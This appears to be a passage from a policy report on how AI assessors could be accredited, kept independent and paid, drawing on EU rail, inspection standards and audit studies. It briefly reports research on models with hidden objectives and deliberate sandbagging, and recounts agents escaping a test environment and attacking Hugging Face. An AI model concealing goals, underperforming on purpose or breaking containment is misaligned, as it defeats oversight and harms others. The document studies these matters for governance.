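The joint inspections seem to have worked, at least for finding weak assessors. Whether patients are safer is harder to say, because devices and reporting rules changed over the same years. The delays are a warning for AI, which has far fewer assessors to lose. A government that combined strict entry rules with a fixed deadline for audits would probably have to relax one of them. It could avoid this by approving assessors well before audits become mandatory and by involving officials from other states or countries from the start.

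### What the AI schemes check

California has passed two laws on AI assessors, and summaries disagree about whether the state will certify them, register them or only hold meetings about them. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, wrote that SB 813 requires the state to certify verifiers by January 2028. The summary at the top of GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) describes a new state commission, but the enacted text lower on the same page does not include one. The successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) explain the confusion. Legislators first gave the job to the attorney general, then to a commission and finally to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency.

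Under the enacted SB 813, that agency designates independent verification organisations (IVOs), meaning AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing risk. By January 1, 2028, it must publish application requirements and criteria, and develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The criteria must take account of an applicant's technical staff, handling of conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. Grounds for removal include misleading reports, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. The act sets no date for the first designation and does not require developers to use an IVO.

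The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor pays a fee and submits contact details, any accreditations it holds, a description of up to 500 words and its operating procedure, but nobody examines its competence first. The law does require the auditor to assign people with the necessary skills, to report what it could not assess and to keep its evidence for ten years. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor after giving it a chance to correct the problem.

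Registration of this kind mostly helps after something has gone wrong. It gives a dissatisfied client or a whistleblower somewhere to complain, but the first developer to hire an incompetent auditor gets no warning. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported that the agency expected an earlier version of the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Examining each auditor, as a rail accreditor does, would presumably cost more.

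Virginia has only ordered a study. HB 797, included in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), asked a legislative commission to report by November 1, 2026, on whether a framework for IVOs is feasible, and to consider licensing only if it recommended a framework. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from an advocacy group that supports auditing, instead described the commission's task as recommending a licensing law. In the US House of Representatives, a discussion draft from June would require IVOs to hold a licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives members released discussion draft* (2026).

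ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is the closest match to the rail standards. It sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures a company uses to govern its AI work. It adds AI-specific requirements to a general standard for certifiers, much as the Agency's scheme does for rail. A certifier that meets it should be able to tell whether a company has sensible procedures and follows them, but finding out whether a model can help someone build a weapon takes quite different skills.

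The EU's AI Act also has notified bodies, with notifying authorities, a stated scope and the same two objection periods as in rail. They assess certain "high-risk" AI systems, such as some that identify people by their faces, but have no role for general-purpose models. The evaluators that developers hire under the EU's Code of Practice therefore do not go through the Act's notification procedure. The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts, and Stan reports that Europe appointed 60 in June 2026.

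| Scheme | Who checks the assessor's competence before it starts? | Must anyone use an approved assessor? |
|---|---|---|
| Rail NoBo | National accreditation body or another national authority | Yes, for an EU certificate |
| California SB 813 | State agency, under criteria due by January 2028 | No |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody; the auditor registers | Yes, for covered audits from January 2029 |
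| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody; the act orders a study | No |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Accreditation body, if the certifier seeks accreditation | No |
| EU AI Act notified bodies | National authority or accreditation body | Only for some high-risk systems |

None of these schemes yet has a tested way to tell whether someone can assess a frontier model. SB 813 could come closest, depending on the criteria the agency writes. Those criteria are due in January 2028, the same month the Illinois audits begin, so the first auditors may well start without a California designation even if they want one.

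### Competence without agreed methods

Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards for judging auditors, Citizen Portal reported. Bennett expected a registry without such standards to produce questionable audits and "breed distrust". The Chamber represents companies that might have to pay for audits, but its objection deserves an answer. A rail accreditor can check whether a NoBo knows how to apply a TSI because the TSI exists. By contrast, an AI accreditor might have to approve an assessor's method for detecting deception in a model when experts disagree about whether the method works.

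The California laws partly reflect this. Under AB 1405, auditors must follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Under SB 813, applicants propose their own tests and measures, so the agency must judge the method as well as the people using it. Virginia's legislators asked their commission whether measurable indicators of AI risk are available. Choosing too soon is also risky. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting California's frontier AI law into practice, warns that a premature response can entrench ineffective policies, although delay leaves society exposed to serious risks.

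But rail shows that the objection is overstated. Accreditors examine AsBos even though AsBos have no list of right answers to work from. They can check whether an AsBo follows the process in Regulation 402/2013 and gives good reasons for its conclusions. Waiting also has a drawback, because the Illinois audits will go ahead whether or not anyone has approved the auditors. Until some authority approves them, each developer will largely decide for itself who is competent to audit it.

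An authority could accredit an assessor provisionally for a year or two, send an observer to its first assessments and renew the accreditation only after reviewing the work. SB 813 would allow some of this, since it would require annual reports from IVOs and regular revision of the criteria. But provisional arrangements tend to last. Once several developers depend on an assessor, an authority may hesitate to drop it, just as the EU postponed its medical-device deadlines when too few notified bodies were ready. A fixed end date would help, particularly if the authority starts approving other assessors long before that date.

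In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, which promotes IVOs, proposes instead that the government set safety outcomes and licensed verifiers compete to find the best ways of checking them. That could produce better methods than an official rulebook written today. But the licensing authority would still need a way to tell good methods from bad ones, and developers might choose the verifier that finds the fewest problems.

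Accrediting assessors for narrow tasks seems more promising, and Ardanuy's schedule shows how this could look. An authority could begin with tasks that have fairly mature methods, such as checking who can get access to a model's files or whether a company followed its own release procedure. It could then add running a specified cyberattack test, and leave judgements about loss of control until there is something solid to examine. Desai argues that neither technical expertise nor experience in auditing controls qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. Separate accreditations would show which kinds of work each assessor is qualified to do. But they would leave the most worrying risks without accredited assessors for some time, so the authority would need to say plainly which questions nobody has yet shown they can answer.

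Proficiency tests with planted faults could help an accreditor decide which assessors are fit. Testing laboratories already take similar tests, in which an organiser sends them identical samples and compares their results. An AI accreditor could give candidates a model with a hidden flaw, or a safety case with a bad inference, and see who notices. These tests don't require agreement on method, because the organiser knows the right answer and candidates can look for it however they like.

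Researchers have already tried this with models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Anthropic to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not. Most outside assessors today have similarly limited access. A candidate's score on such a test would depend on access as well as skill, so an accreditor should give candidates the access they would have on a real job.

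Assessors may learn to recognise the kinds of fault that organisers tend to plant, so organisers would need to keep inventing new ones. A planted flaw may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training.

The tests can also show that no assessor is ready. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which deliberately performed below their real ability. A second team could not reliably identify which ones did. For a task like that, Bennett's objection holds, and an accreditor should accredit no one until someone can pass the test.

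## How separate must an assessor be from the company it assesses?

An assessor who finds a hidden flaw in a model may hesitate to report it if the developer owns part of the assessor's firm. Governments and accreditors therefore limit the ties that assessors may have with the companies they examine. On railways, these limits depend on the job the assessor is doing.

Independence, impartiality and objectivity are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. Impartiality means freedom from bias in judgement. Objectivity, in its everyday sense, means that the conclusions follow from the evidence. Official definitions blur these distinctions. The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines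 impartiality as a kind of objectivity, and the certification standard ISO/IEC 17065, quoted in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Impartiality*, lists independence among the words that help to convey impartiality.

An assessor can have one of these qualities without the others. An inspector with no ties to a manufacturer may still be prejudiced against it, while an employee may report honestly on a colleague's work. Either could misread a test result. An accreditor can check shareholdings, contracts and reporting lines much more easily than it can detect bias, so it checks independence partly as a proxy for impartiality.

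ILAC's *Application of ISO/IEC 17020:2012 for the Accreditation of Inspection Bodies* (2020), guidance from the global association of accreditors, notes that even the strictest type of independence removes only some of the risks to impartiality. IAS's *Understanding ISO/IEC 17020 Handbook* (2021), a training manual from an American accreditor, lists several risks that can affect an assessor with no ownership ties, including fear of losing a client, too much trust in familiar people, and intimidation.

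### Article 31 of the rail directive

Article 31 of the European Union's rail directive sets the rules for NoBos in six clauses:

1. The assessor must be a third party, independent of the organisation or manufacturer whose product it assesses.
2. The assessor, its top managers and its assessment staff must all be impartial.
3. None of them may be the designer, manufacturer, supplier, installer, purchaser, owner, user or maintainer of the products they assess, or represent anyone who is.
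4. None of them may take a direct part in designing, building, marketing, installing, using or maintaining those products, or do anything else that may conflict with their independence of judgement. This applies "in particular, to consultancy services".
5. The assessor must make sure that the work of its subsidiaries and subcontractors does not affect its confidentiality, objectivity or impartiality.
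6. The assessor and its staff must work with integrity and competence, free from any pressure or inducement, "particularly financial", that might influence their results.

Clause 3 allows personal use, so inspectors may still travel on trains they have certified.

The ban on consultancy prevents assessors from reviewing their own work. An engineer who had advised a manufacturer on its brakes would later have to judge that advice, and might be reluctant to find fault with it. A NoBo can still explain why a design fails a requirement, but the line between explaining and advising is unclear, because a good explanation of what is wrong often suggests how to fix it.

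Clause 1 makes an exception for assessors that belong to a trade association, even if its members design, build or use the products being assessed. Such an assessor can count as a third party if it demonstrates that it is independent and has no conflict of interest. The exception seems reasonable for an association with hundreds of members, none of which can control the assessor, but it would be harder to justify for frontier AI. If the Frontier Model Forum, which four developers founded, set up its own assessor, each of them would probably have a large say in it, and all of them might gain from lenient reports.

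The article covers the assessor's managers, staff, subsidiaries and subcontractors, but not a parent company or the parent's other businesses, to which only the general requirement of independence in clause 1 applies. People could therefore dispute whether an assessor that belongs to a railway or an engineering consultancy is independent enough.

### Inspection types A, B and C

A different law, Regulation 402/2013, governs AsBos and allows three degrees of separation. These are types A, B and C in the 2012 edition of the inspection standard, ISO/IEC 17020.

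| Type | Relationship to companies that design, make or use the items inspected | Clients | Third party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Separate from all of them | Anyone | Yes |
| B | A separate, identifiable part of one of them | Only its parent organisation | No |
| C | An identifiable part of one of them, but not necessarily a separate one | Its parent organisation, others or both | No |

Even in a type C body, the person who designed or built an item may not inspect it, unless a regulation explicitly allows this.

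Some type A rules are absolute. According to ILAC, an inspection body that also designs the items it inspects cannot make up for this with internal controls. The rule covers the whole category of item, so a firm that designs pressure vessels cannot be a type A inspector of anyone's pressure vessels.

The rules on ownership are more flexible. An inspection body may share an owner with a manufacturer if the owner cannot influence the outcome of an inspection. The IAS handbook gives tests for this, such as whether the owner can influence which inspector is assigned to a particular customer, what the inspector decides or how much the inspector earns. An accreditor could apply the same tests to an AI assessor's investors.

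ISO is replacing the three types with two. It published a new edition of the standard on March 27, 2026, and inspection bodies have three years to move to it, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*. The new edition keeps type A and merges the other two into "type non-A". All inspection bodies must still be impartial, but their degree of independence can vary, according to CITA's *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026). In *Publication of ISO IEC 17020:2026*, the Singapore Accreditation Council welcomes a greater emphasis on how bodies manage risks to impartiality than on "how the org chart looks".

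NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a comparison of the two editions by Australia's accreditor, shows that the new edition also drops the type B requirement for separate reporting lines. The conditions for type non-A are close to those for the old type C, so a reader who sees "non-A" on a report will not know whether the inspectors had their own department or worked alongside the designers.

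### More separation at higher SILs

The rail standards EN 50126 and EN 50129 call for more organisational separation as the SIL rises. The Estonian standards body, EVS (2017), says the second part of EN 50126 gives guidance on "organisation and independence of roles". According to the software-tool company LDRA, the idea also appears in IEC 61508, the general safety standard on which the rail standards are based.

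Intertek (2026), a testing company, describes how IEC 61508 ties an assessor's independence to the safety integrity level (SIL). At lower SILs, a company may be able to rely on peer review and on separating roles internally. At higher SILs this is often not enough, and the standard increasingly calls for assessors with separate managers and a separate organisation. This reserves the most independent assessors, who are scarce and expensive, for the systems whose failure would be worst.

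The weakness of tying separation to the SIL is that a team that sets the SIL too low gets a less demanding development process and may also get a less separate assessor, who could be less willing to challenge it. Separation also removes only some reasons for keeping quiet about a problem, and it does not help an assessor notice one. On the Cambrian lines, for example, the ISA came from outside and still missed a fault.

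### Assessors inside a railway and a consultancy

Britain's Network Certification Body (NCB) belongs to Network Rail, its main client. In an interview with RailStaff, *NCB* (2022), managing director Sam Brunker said that NCB had about 50 engineers and had done the independent safety assessment for 70% to 80% of infrastructure projects over the previous ten years. He explained that accreditors want assessors to be free from pressures that conflict with impartial reporting, and that making NCB a separate legal entity was a good way to achieve this. The main worry was that the pressure on a project nearing completion would spread to its assessors. He said NCB had found some serious safety issues, which were always expensive and slow to fix, but declined to give details.

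As a separate company, NCB can have its own managers and contracts, but Network Rail still owns it. NCB's *Scheme Rules for Assessment of Railway Projects* (2024) commit it to making a small profit and meeting "strategic shareholder objectives". They also ask customers to report any threat to impartiality, which is a weak safeguard when the customer is the owner. NCB's *Accreditation and certifications* lists it as accredited to act as an AsBo, a DeBo and an approved body (the British successor to the NoBo). NCB could therefore do all three jobs on a Network Rail project.

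UKAS accredits NCB's AsBo work as type C. Brunker described NCB's service as "what is sometimes called third-party assurance", but under the standard a type C inspection does not count as third-party. Readers can at least see from the type C label that there is a relationship to consider. To find out whether ownership affects the results, someone would have to compare NCB's findings on Network Rail's projects with its findings on similar projects for other clients.

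Ricardo, an engineering consultancy, has a different problem, because its rail business includes both certifiers and consultants, and a client might hire one group to help with a design and the other to assess it. Lloyd's Register's two roles on the Fyra high-speed train raised a similar concern. Ricardo said in a September 2025 letter that its certification companies employ their own managers and decision makers and have a separate brand. External impartiality committees help review the arrangements. The managing director of the rail business also promised that Ricardo's other companies would not compromise the certifiers' impartiality.

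When a potential conflict of interest arises, Ricardo assesses whether it can eliminate or mitigate the risk. Mitigation may be enough for a tie between sister companies, since the type A rules allow common ownership without influence. It would not be enough if the certifiers had advised on the design, because Article 31 bans that outright. The letter lists procedures but gives no example of a job that Ricardo turned down, and such an example would be stronger evidence. ILAC warns accreditors that such documents may not show that an assessor has integrity.

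### The dispute over in-house AsBos

The lighter rules for AsBos led to a dispute that Jovicic addressed for the EU Agency for Railways in 2022. Some NoBos were refusing reports from type B and C AsBos, which may work inside the applicant's own company, arguing that these AsBos were less independent than a third party. They also treated AsBos as their subcontractors, who would have to meet the same independence requirements as the NoBo.

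Jovicic ruled that a NoBo must accept an AsBo's results whatever its type, and gave several reasons:

- Regulation 402/2013 allows all three types and does not restrict the acceptance of their reports.
- The applicant hires the AsBo, so the AsBo is not the NoBo's subcontractor.
- An accreditor or other authority has already checked the AsBo, and EU law tells assessors to avoid repeating work.
- Neither the regulation nor the inspection standard ranks the types by impartiality or quality.

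The NoBo should still check that the AsBo's accreditation is valid and covers the work, and that the report is about the same system. It can also question particular results if it documents its doubts. For instance, it may object to a questionable assumption about braking distances, but not to the fact that the person who accepted it works for the applicant. The ruling is non-binding guidance, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of EU law.

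This is a convincing reading of the law, because a NoBo that rejected every in-house report would take away a choice that the regulation gives applicants. But the standard's lack of a ranking does not show that in-house assessors are equally willing to report bad news.

The rules seem backwards at first, because they require more separation for the assessor whose work is easier to check. A NoBo must be a third party, even though it mostly compares evidence with written requirements, which another engineer could repeat. An AsBo makes judgements that no rulebook settles, where bias would be hardest to spot, but it can be in-house. One likely reason is that other countries need to trust a NoBo's certificate. Another is that judging the risks of a change takes detailed knowledge of the railway, and the people who have it often work there.

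### AI assessors under the same tests

Some current AI assessors could not qualify as type A. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's models, but a company that designs frontier models could not be a type A assessor of a rival's models. The 2026 edition makes this explicit by extending the ban to "similar competitive items".

An investor that owns part of both a developer and the firm that assesses it would need a closer look. The assessor would probably pass the type A test if the investor had a small stake and no say in either business. It would probably fail if the investor had a director on both boards, unless those directors had no influence over assessments. Individual assessors may have a stake too, as Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier AI experts hold shares in developers. They would forbid the lead auditor to own shares directly in the company under audit, but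 would let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. They would allow this partly because former employees may find it hard to sell shares in a private company quickly.

Consulting for a developer is a clearer conflict. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an outside body that acts for a product's provider and under the provider's control is doing a first-party assessment, just as the provider is when it checks its own product. Much of what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, in which outsiders lend their expertise to the developer's own assessment, would probably count as first-party assessment. The work may be valuable, but a developer should not present it as an independent check. A firm that helped build a developer's safety tests would also be a poor choice to audit them later.

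Non-disclosure agreements are normal in rail. NCB's staff sign them, and NCB generally needs a customer's written consent before it passes on what it has learned. A developer's right to review a report before publication is more worrying. The type A rules disqualify an inspector if a contract lets the manufacturer influence the outcome. A right to correct factual errors or remove trade secrets need not give the developer such influence, but a right to delete a conclusion would. Outsiders usually cannot tell which right a developer has because few of these contracts are public, though OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for pre-release testing. Brundage and colleagues suggest documenting the developer's comments on a draft and, where appropriate, including them in the final record.

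Secrecy also makes an assessor's other ties matter more. Buck, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, used the term "evidence-laundering" on the forum LessWrong to describe a report whose conclusion relies on facts it leaves out. Buck did not mean the term as a criticism, since leaving facts out may be the only way to protect a developer's secrets. But readers who cannot see the evidence cannot check whether the conclusion follows from it, so they have to rely on the assessor's reputation and independence.

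An assessor's dependence on a developer for access is harder to fit into the rail rules. Rail applicants need a NoBo's certificate, but an AI developer can usually decide whether to invite an assessor back. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes developers as choosing when to engage assessors and how deeply. This control over access surely counts as a pressure under clause 6 of Article 31, even if no money changes hands. Money can add to the pressure. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small and could come to depend on one developer's fees. Buck agreed with a reader that the tension is concerning, but added that Redwood could survive without official relationships with developers.

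Assessors could respond by marking down developers that refuse access, which Brundage and colleagues recommend when the refusal lacks a good reason. Financial auditors do something similar. Penalizing secrecy encourages openness, but Buck warns that people who know the facts may stop taking the ratings seriously. After AI Lab Watch, which rates developers, gave Google a poor mark for security because the company had disclosed little about it, some Google DeepMind employees found the ratings less credible.

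Joint research is the hardest tie to judge, because it can also be one of the best ways to learn how a model works. An assessor who studies deception in a model with its developer may come to trust the developer too much, but will also know more about where to look. The problem is more serious if they design a safeguard together and the developer builds it into the model. Article 31 would then bar the assessor from assessing that model, because the assessor had helped to design it, while the type non-A rules would allow the assessment as long as different people did it.

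### Independence in AI laws and codes

Recent AI measures are much less specific than Article 31. Illinois requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest, California's SB 813 leaves the criteria to a state agency, and the White House accord does not define independence. The think tank interface's *Position Statement* called on the EU's AI Office to set up an accreditation scheme covering evaluators' independence as well as their competence.

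Some proposals would embed outside assessors within AI companies, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. The Center warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Embedding would give assessors a much better view of the company, but they would work every day beside the people they assess, so it would matter even more than usual who chose and paid them.

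Assessors have begun to write rules for themselves. Brundage and colleagues report that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, requires assessors to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Disclosure is useful, but it leaves the reader to decide how much a conflict matters. Rail assessors have to disclose less to the public because the law and the accreditor have already ruled out the worst conflicts.

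Brundage and colleagues would make the rules stricter at each higher AI Assurance Level (AAL). An AAL-1 audit would need only standard conflict-of-interest disclosures. At AAL-2, auditors would need accreditation, published terms of engagement, income from a range of clients and cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditor and developer. An AAL-3 audit would involve several auditors, and someone other than the developer would have to pay them.

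This resembles the way separation increases with the SIL, except that an AAL does not depend on how dangerous a failure would be. A developer with a very dangerous model could therefore have an AAL-1 audit, which has the lightest rules on independence. A regulator could avoid this by requiring more separation for models with more dangerous abilities, as the rail standards do for equipment whose failure would be more dangerous.

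### What separation costs

Strict separation can leave an assessor knowing too little about the system. ILAC accepts that in some sectors most people able to inspect an item already work with it, and offers type C as the alternative. Frontier AI is probably such a sector, because few people outside the developers have trained or secured a leading model. Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding every expert who owns shares in a developer could leave too few auditors. Where a long cooling-off period would be too restrictive, they would let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors, under a lead auditor who meets the stricter rules. They concede that the lead auditor might be a front for the subcontractor, and suggest requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings.

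However, an assessor with no ties to the company can gain much of this knowledge through access. An outsider who can read internal documents, interview engineers and examine the model's workings may learn most of what a former employee knows. A developer that withholds such access makes outsiders look ignorant, and could then use that to argue for relying on insiders.

Dividing the work might also help. Buck distinguishes producing facts about a model, for instance by testing it, from weighing all the evidence, and doubts that one organisation needs to do both. People with close ties to the developer could run the tests that need inside knowledge, while a more separate assessor repeats a sample of them and judges what the results mean. That assessor would still need enough access to notice if the insiders had left out an important test.

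## Who should choose and pay the assessor?

On EU railways, the applicant chooses and pays its NoBo. Even a NoBo with no other ties to the applicant has a reason to please it, because the applicant will need more certificates and can hire a different NoBo for them. Frontier AI developers usually choose their outside assessors too.

### Why the applicant chooses

Industry has long paid for its own inspectors. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, according to Tech Policy Press. It grew into the first TÜV, part of a family of German inspection organisations. Because the association also insured the boilers, it presumably stood to lose money if it passed a dangerous one, whereas a NoBo does not insure the trains it certifies.

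There are still good reasons to let the applicant choose. The company that wants the certificate pays, rather than taxpayers. And when applicants can choose among NoBos, one slow or expensive national assessor cannot hold up every project in its country, which matters in a system meant to open up trade.

The applicant is often also the buyer of the equipment. A railway that will run new signalling for decades, and is itself responsible for declaring it compliant, has a strong interest in finding the supplier's mistakes before delivery. This argument is weaker when the manufacturer is the applicant, and weaker still for a frontier AI developer, which designs the model, sells it and hires the assessor.

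The EU does restrict the payments that people doing the assessments may receive. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/779* (2019) covers bodies that certify the companies in charge of maintaining rail vehicles. It forbids these bodies to pay the staff responsible for checks by the number of checks they perform or by the results. Paying per check would reward inspectors for rushing, and a bonus for each pass would reward them for overlooking faults. For NoBos, the main limits are Article 31's ban on financial inducements and the duty to tell one another about refused certificates.

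These rules protect individual inspectors better than the firm. An inspector on a fixed salary loses no pay by refusing a certificate, but the firm may lose the client. The inspector's managers know this when they decide whom to promote and whom to send to an important client.

### What an honest report can cost

Suppose only five companies need a certain kind of assessment, and an assessor works for one of them. The assessor makes a profit of $500,000 a year from the contract and expects to keep it for six more years, so the contract is worth $3 million to the assessor, ignoring interest. The assessor then finds a serious flaw in the client's system.

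If the assessor reports the flaw, there is an even chance that the client will replace the assessor, which can't make up the lost work because the other four companies already have assessors. An honest report therefore costs it half of $3 million, or $1.5 million, on average. If it passes the system and gets caught, it loses its accreditation and the whole $3 million, and pays another $2 million in damages and legal costs, for a total loss of $5 million. Reporting the flaw is therefore the better financial choice only if the chance of getting caught is above 1.5 ÷ 5, or 30%.

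The answer changes a good deal with the assessor's position:

| Assessor's position | Average cost of an honest report | Cost of getting caught | Honesty pays if the chance of getting caught is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has one of five possible clients | $1.5 million | $5 million | 30% |
| Has one client but could find another within a year | $0.25 million | $5 million | 5% |
| Has all five clients on the same terms | $1.5 million | $17 million | 9% |
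| An authority assigns the client and guarantees the contract | Nothing | $5 million | Zero |

The figures are invented, but the first row is probably closest to frontier AI, which has few developers and many small assessors. The chance of getting caught may also be far below 30% when failures are rare. If a bad system has a one in 20 chance of failing visibly, and investigators trace half of such failures back to the assessment, the chance of getting caught is 2.5%. The penalty would then have to be $60 million to outweigh the lost contract, and a small assessor could not pay that much.

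Few assessors would knowingly pass a dangerous system for money. The incentive to please a paying client matters more when the evidence is doubtful, because an assessor can then give the client the benefit of the doubt without feeling dishonest. An authority could weaken this incentive by taking the choice of assessor away from the client. It could also check assessors' work before anything fails, so that those who are too lenient are more likely to be caught. A trial in India combined these two measures.

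### The trial in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of plants that could pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and water, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The written safeguards seemed strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

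Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random and changed four things for those plants over two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
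2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900. This was enough to cover the average cost of an audit and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The study calls these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

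At the other plants, which kept the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, they reported 93% of plants as compliant, but back-checks found that 41% were. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would look acceptable without seeming too good. These plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, well below the cost of doing one properly, so some auditors probably hadn't taken all the measurements.

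Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully when the plant had not chosen them. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants discharged less into the water. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mainly for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. Better auditing would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had ignored the results.

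The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the treated plants got them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had an effect of their own, but the researchers had no randomised comparison to confirm it. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but not back-checked can still invent the readings. With back-checks alone, a lenient auditor would still win clients more easily. A government that introduced only central payment could not rely on this trial to predict the result.

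The accuracy payments rewarded auditors for agreeing with a second measurement, whether the plant passed or failed, so they did not encourage auditors to pass everyone. They may still seem to conflict with the rail rule against paying staff by results. A rail or AI regulator that wanted to copy them would have to word its rules to distinguish paying for accuracy from paying by results.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought about $7,300 in benefits, but called these numbers far from definitive. They also warned that the effects could fade after two years, for instance if the people doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

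Back-checks would be harder for frontier AI. Two technicians can measure the same waste water with the same method and expect similar numbers, but assessors have no agreed method for detecting deception in a model. An authority could start by back-checking work that a second team can repeat, such as a sample of the assessor's hacking tests or its checks on who has access to a model's files.

### A fake hip implant

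In 2012, reporters from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph tested notified bodies for medical devices with an invented metal hip implant. They based it on a real implant that had been recalled worldwide over safety concerns, and their file stated that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions. They presented the implant to 14 notified bodies in five countries, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012).

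Notified bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic provisionally approved the implant, and one varied its fee with the outcome, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. The reporters found that notified bodies competed on price, speed and promised success rates, and that a certificate cost from €2,750 to €50,000. Only a few said they would insist on a clinical study. An official of the Czech body, ITC, told the reporters that it was on the manufacturer's side, "not on the side of patients". Building Better Healthcare's *Undercover probe reveals continuing failures in medical device regulations* reported that a representative of the Slovak body boasted of never having had an application rejected.

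*Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes a sales meeting in Seoul between undercover reporters and a company that called itself ITC's exclusive partner and said it had over 1,000 clients. One employee told the reporters, "We only focus on how to help our clients."

ITC said it had complied with the law. A spokesman for SGS, another company in the investigation, said the full technical review would have exposed the problem and the implant would not have been certified, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. The test cannot rule this out, because the approvals were provisional. The reporters also had no comparison group of notified bodies that manufacturers did not pay. The investigation is good evidence of how some notified bodies treated a prospective customer, but the Gujarat trial is much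 better evidence that who pays an assessor can change what it reports.

The EU later tightened the entry rules, but *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe* notes that the newer regulation still relies on commercial notified bodies. Manufacturers still choose and pay these bodies.

### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR to look into it, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis in August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

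METR took no fee, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) disclosed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the team accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models and spent about $400,000 of them over six days at the company's offices. The team used AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work because many were millions of words or word fragments long. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and some of the agents under investigation ran on the same model. Stan pointed out both the source of the credits and that the models were related.

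The credits are a weaker inducement than a fee because METR could not spend them on salaries or save them for later. The other terms seem more worrying. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which left out the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report.

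Wijk and colleagues, who depended on a developer's goodwill, wrote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their main conclusions. The assessor in the worked example faces the same problem, but with future fees at stake instead of future access.

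Even so, the team published findings embarrassing to OpenAI, including that about 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied much more data after the team pointed out gaps. The investigators also said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. An assessor in a weak position can evidently do useful work when the developer cooperates. A less cooperative developer could have offered the same terms and then refused the extra data.

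OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* called this work a "third-party assessment". One reader of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted a neutral party to have the same access and editorial freedom as US transport accident investigators, by law if necessary.

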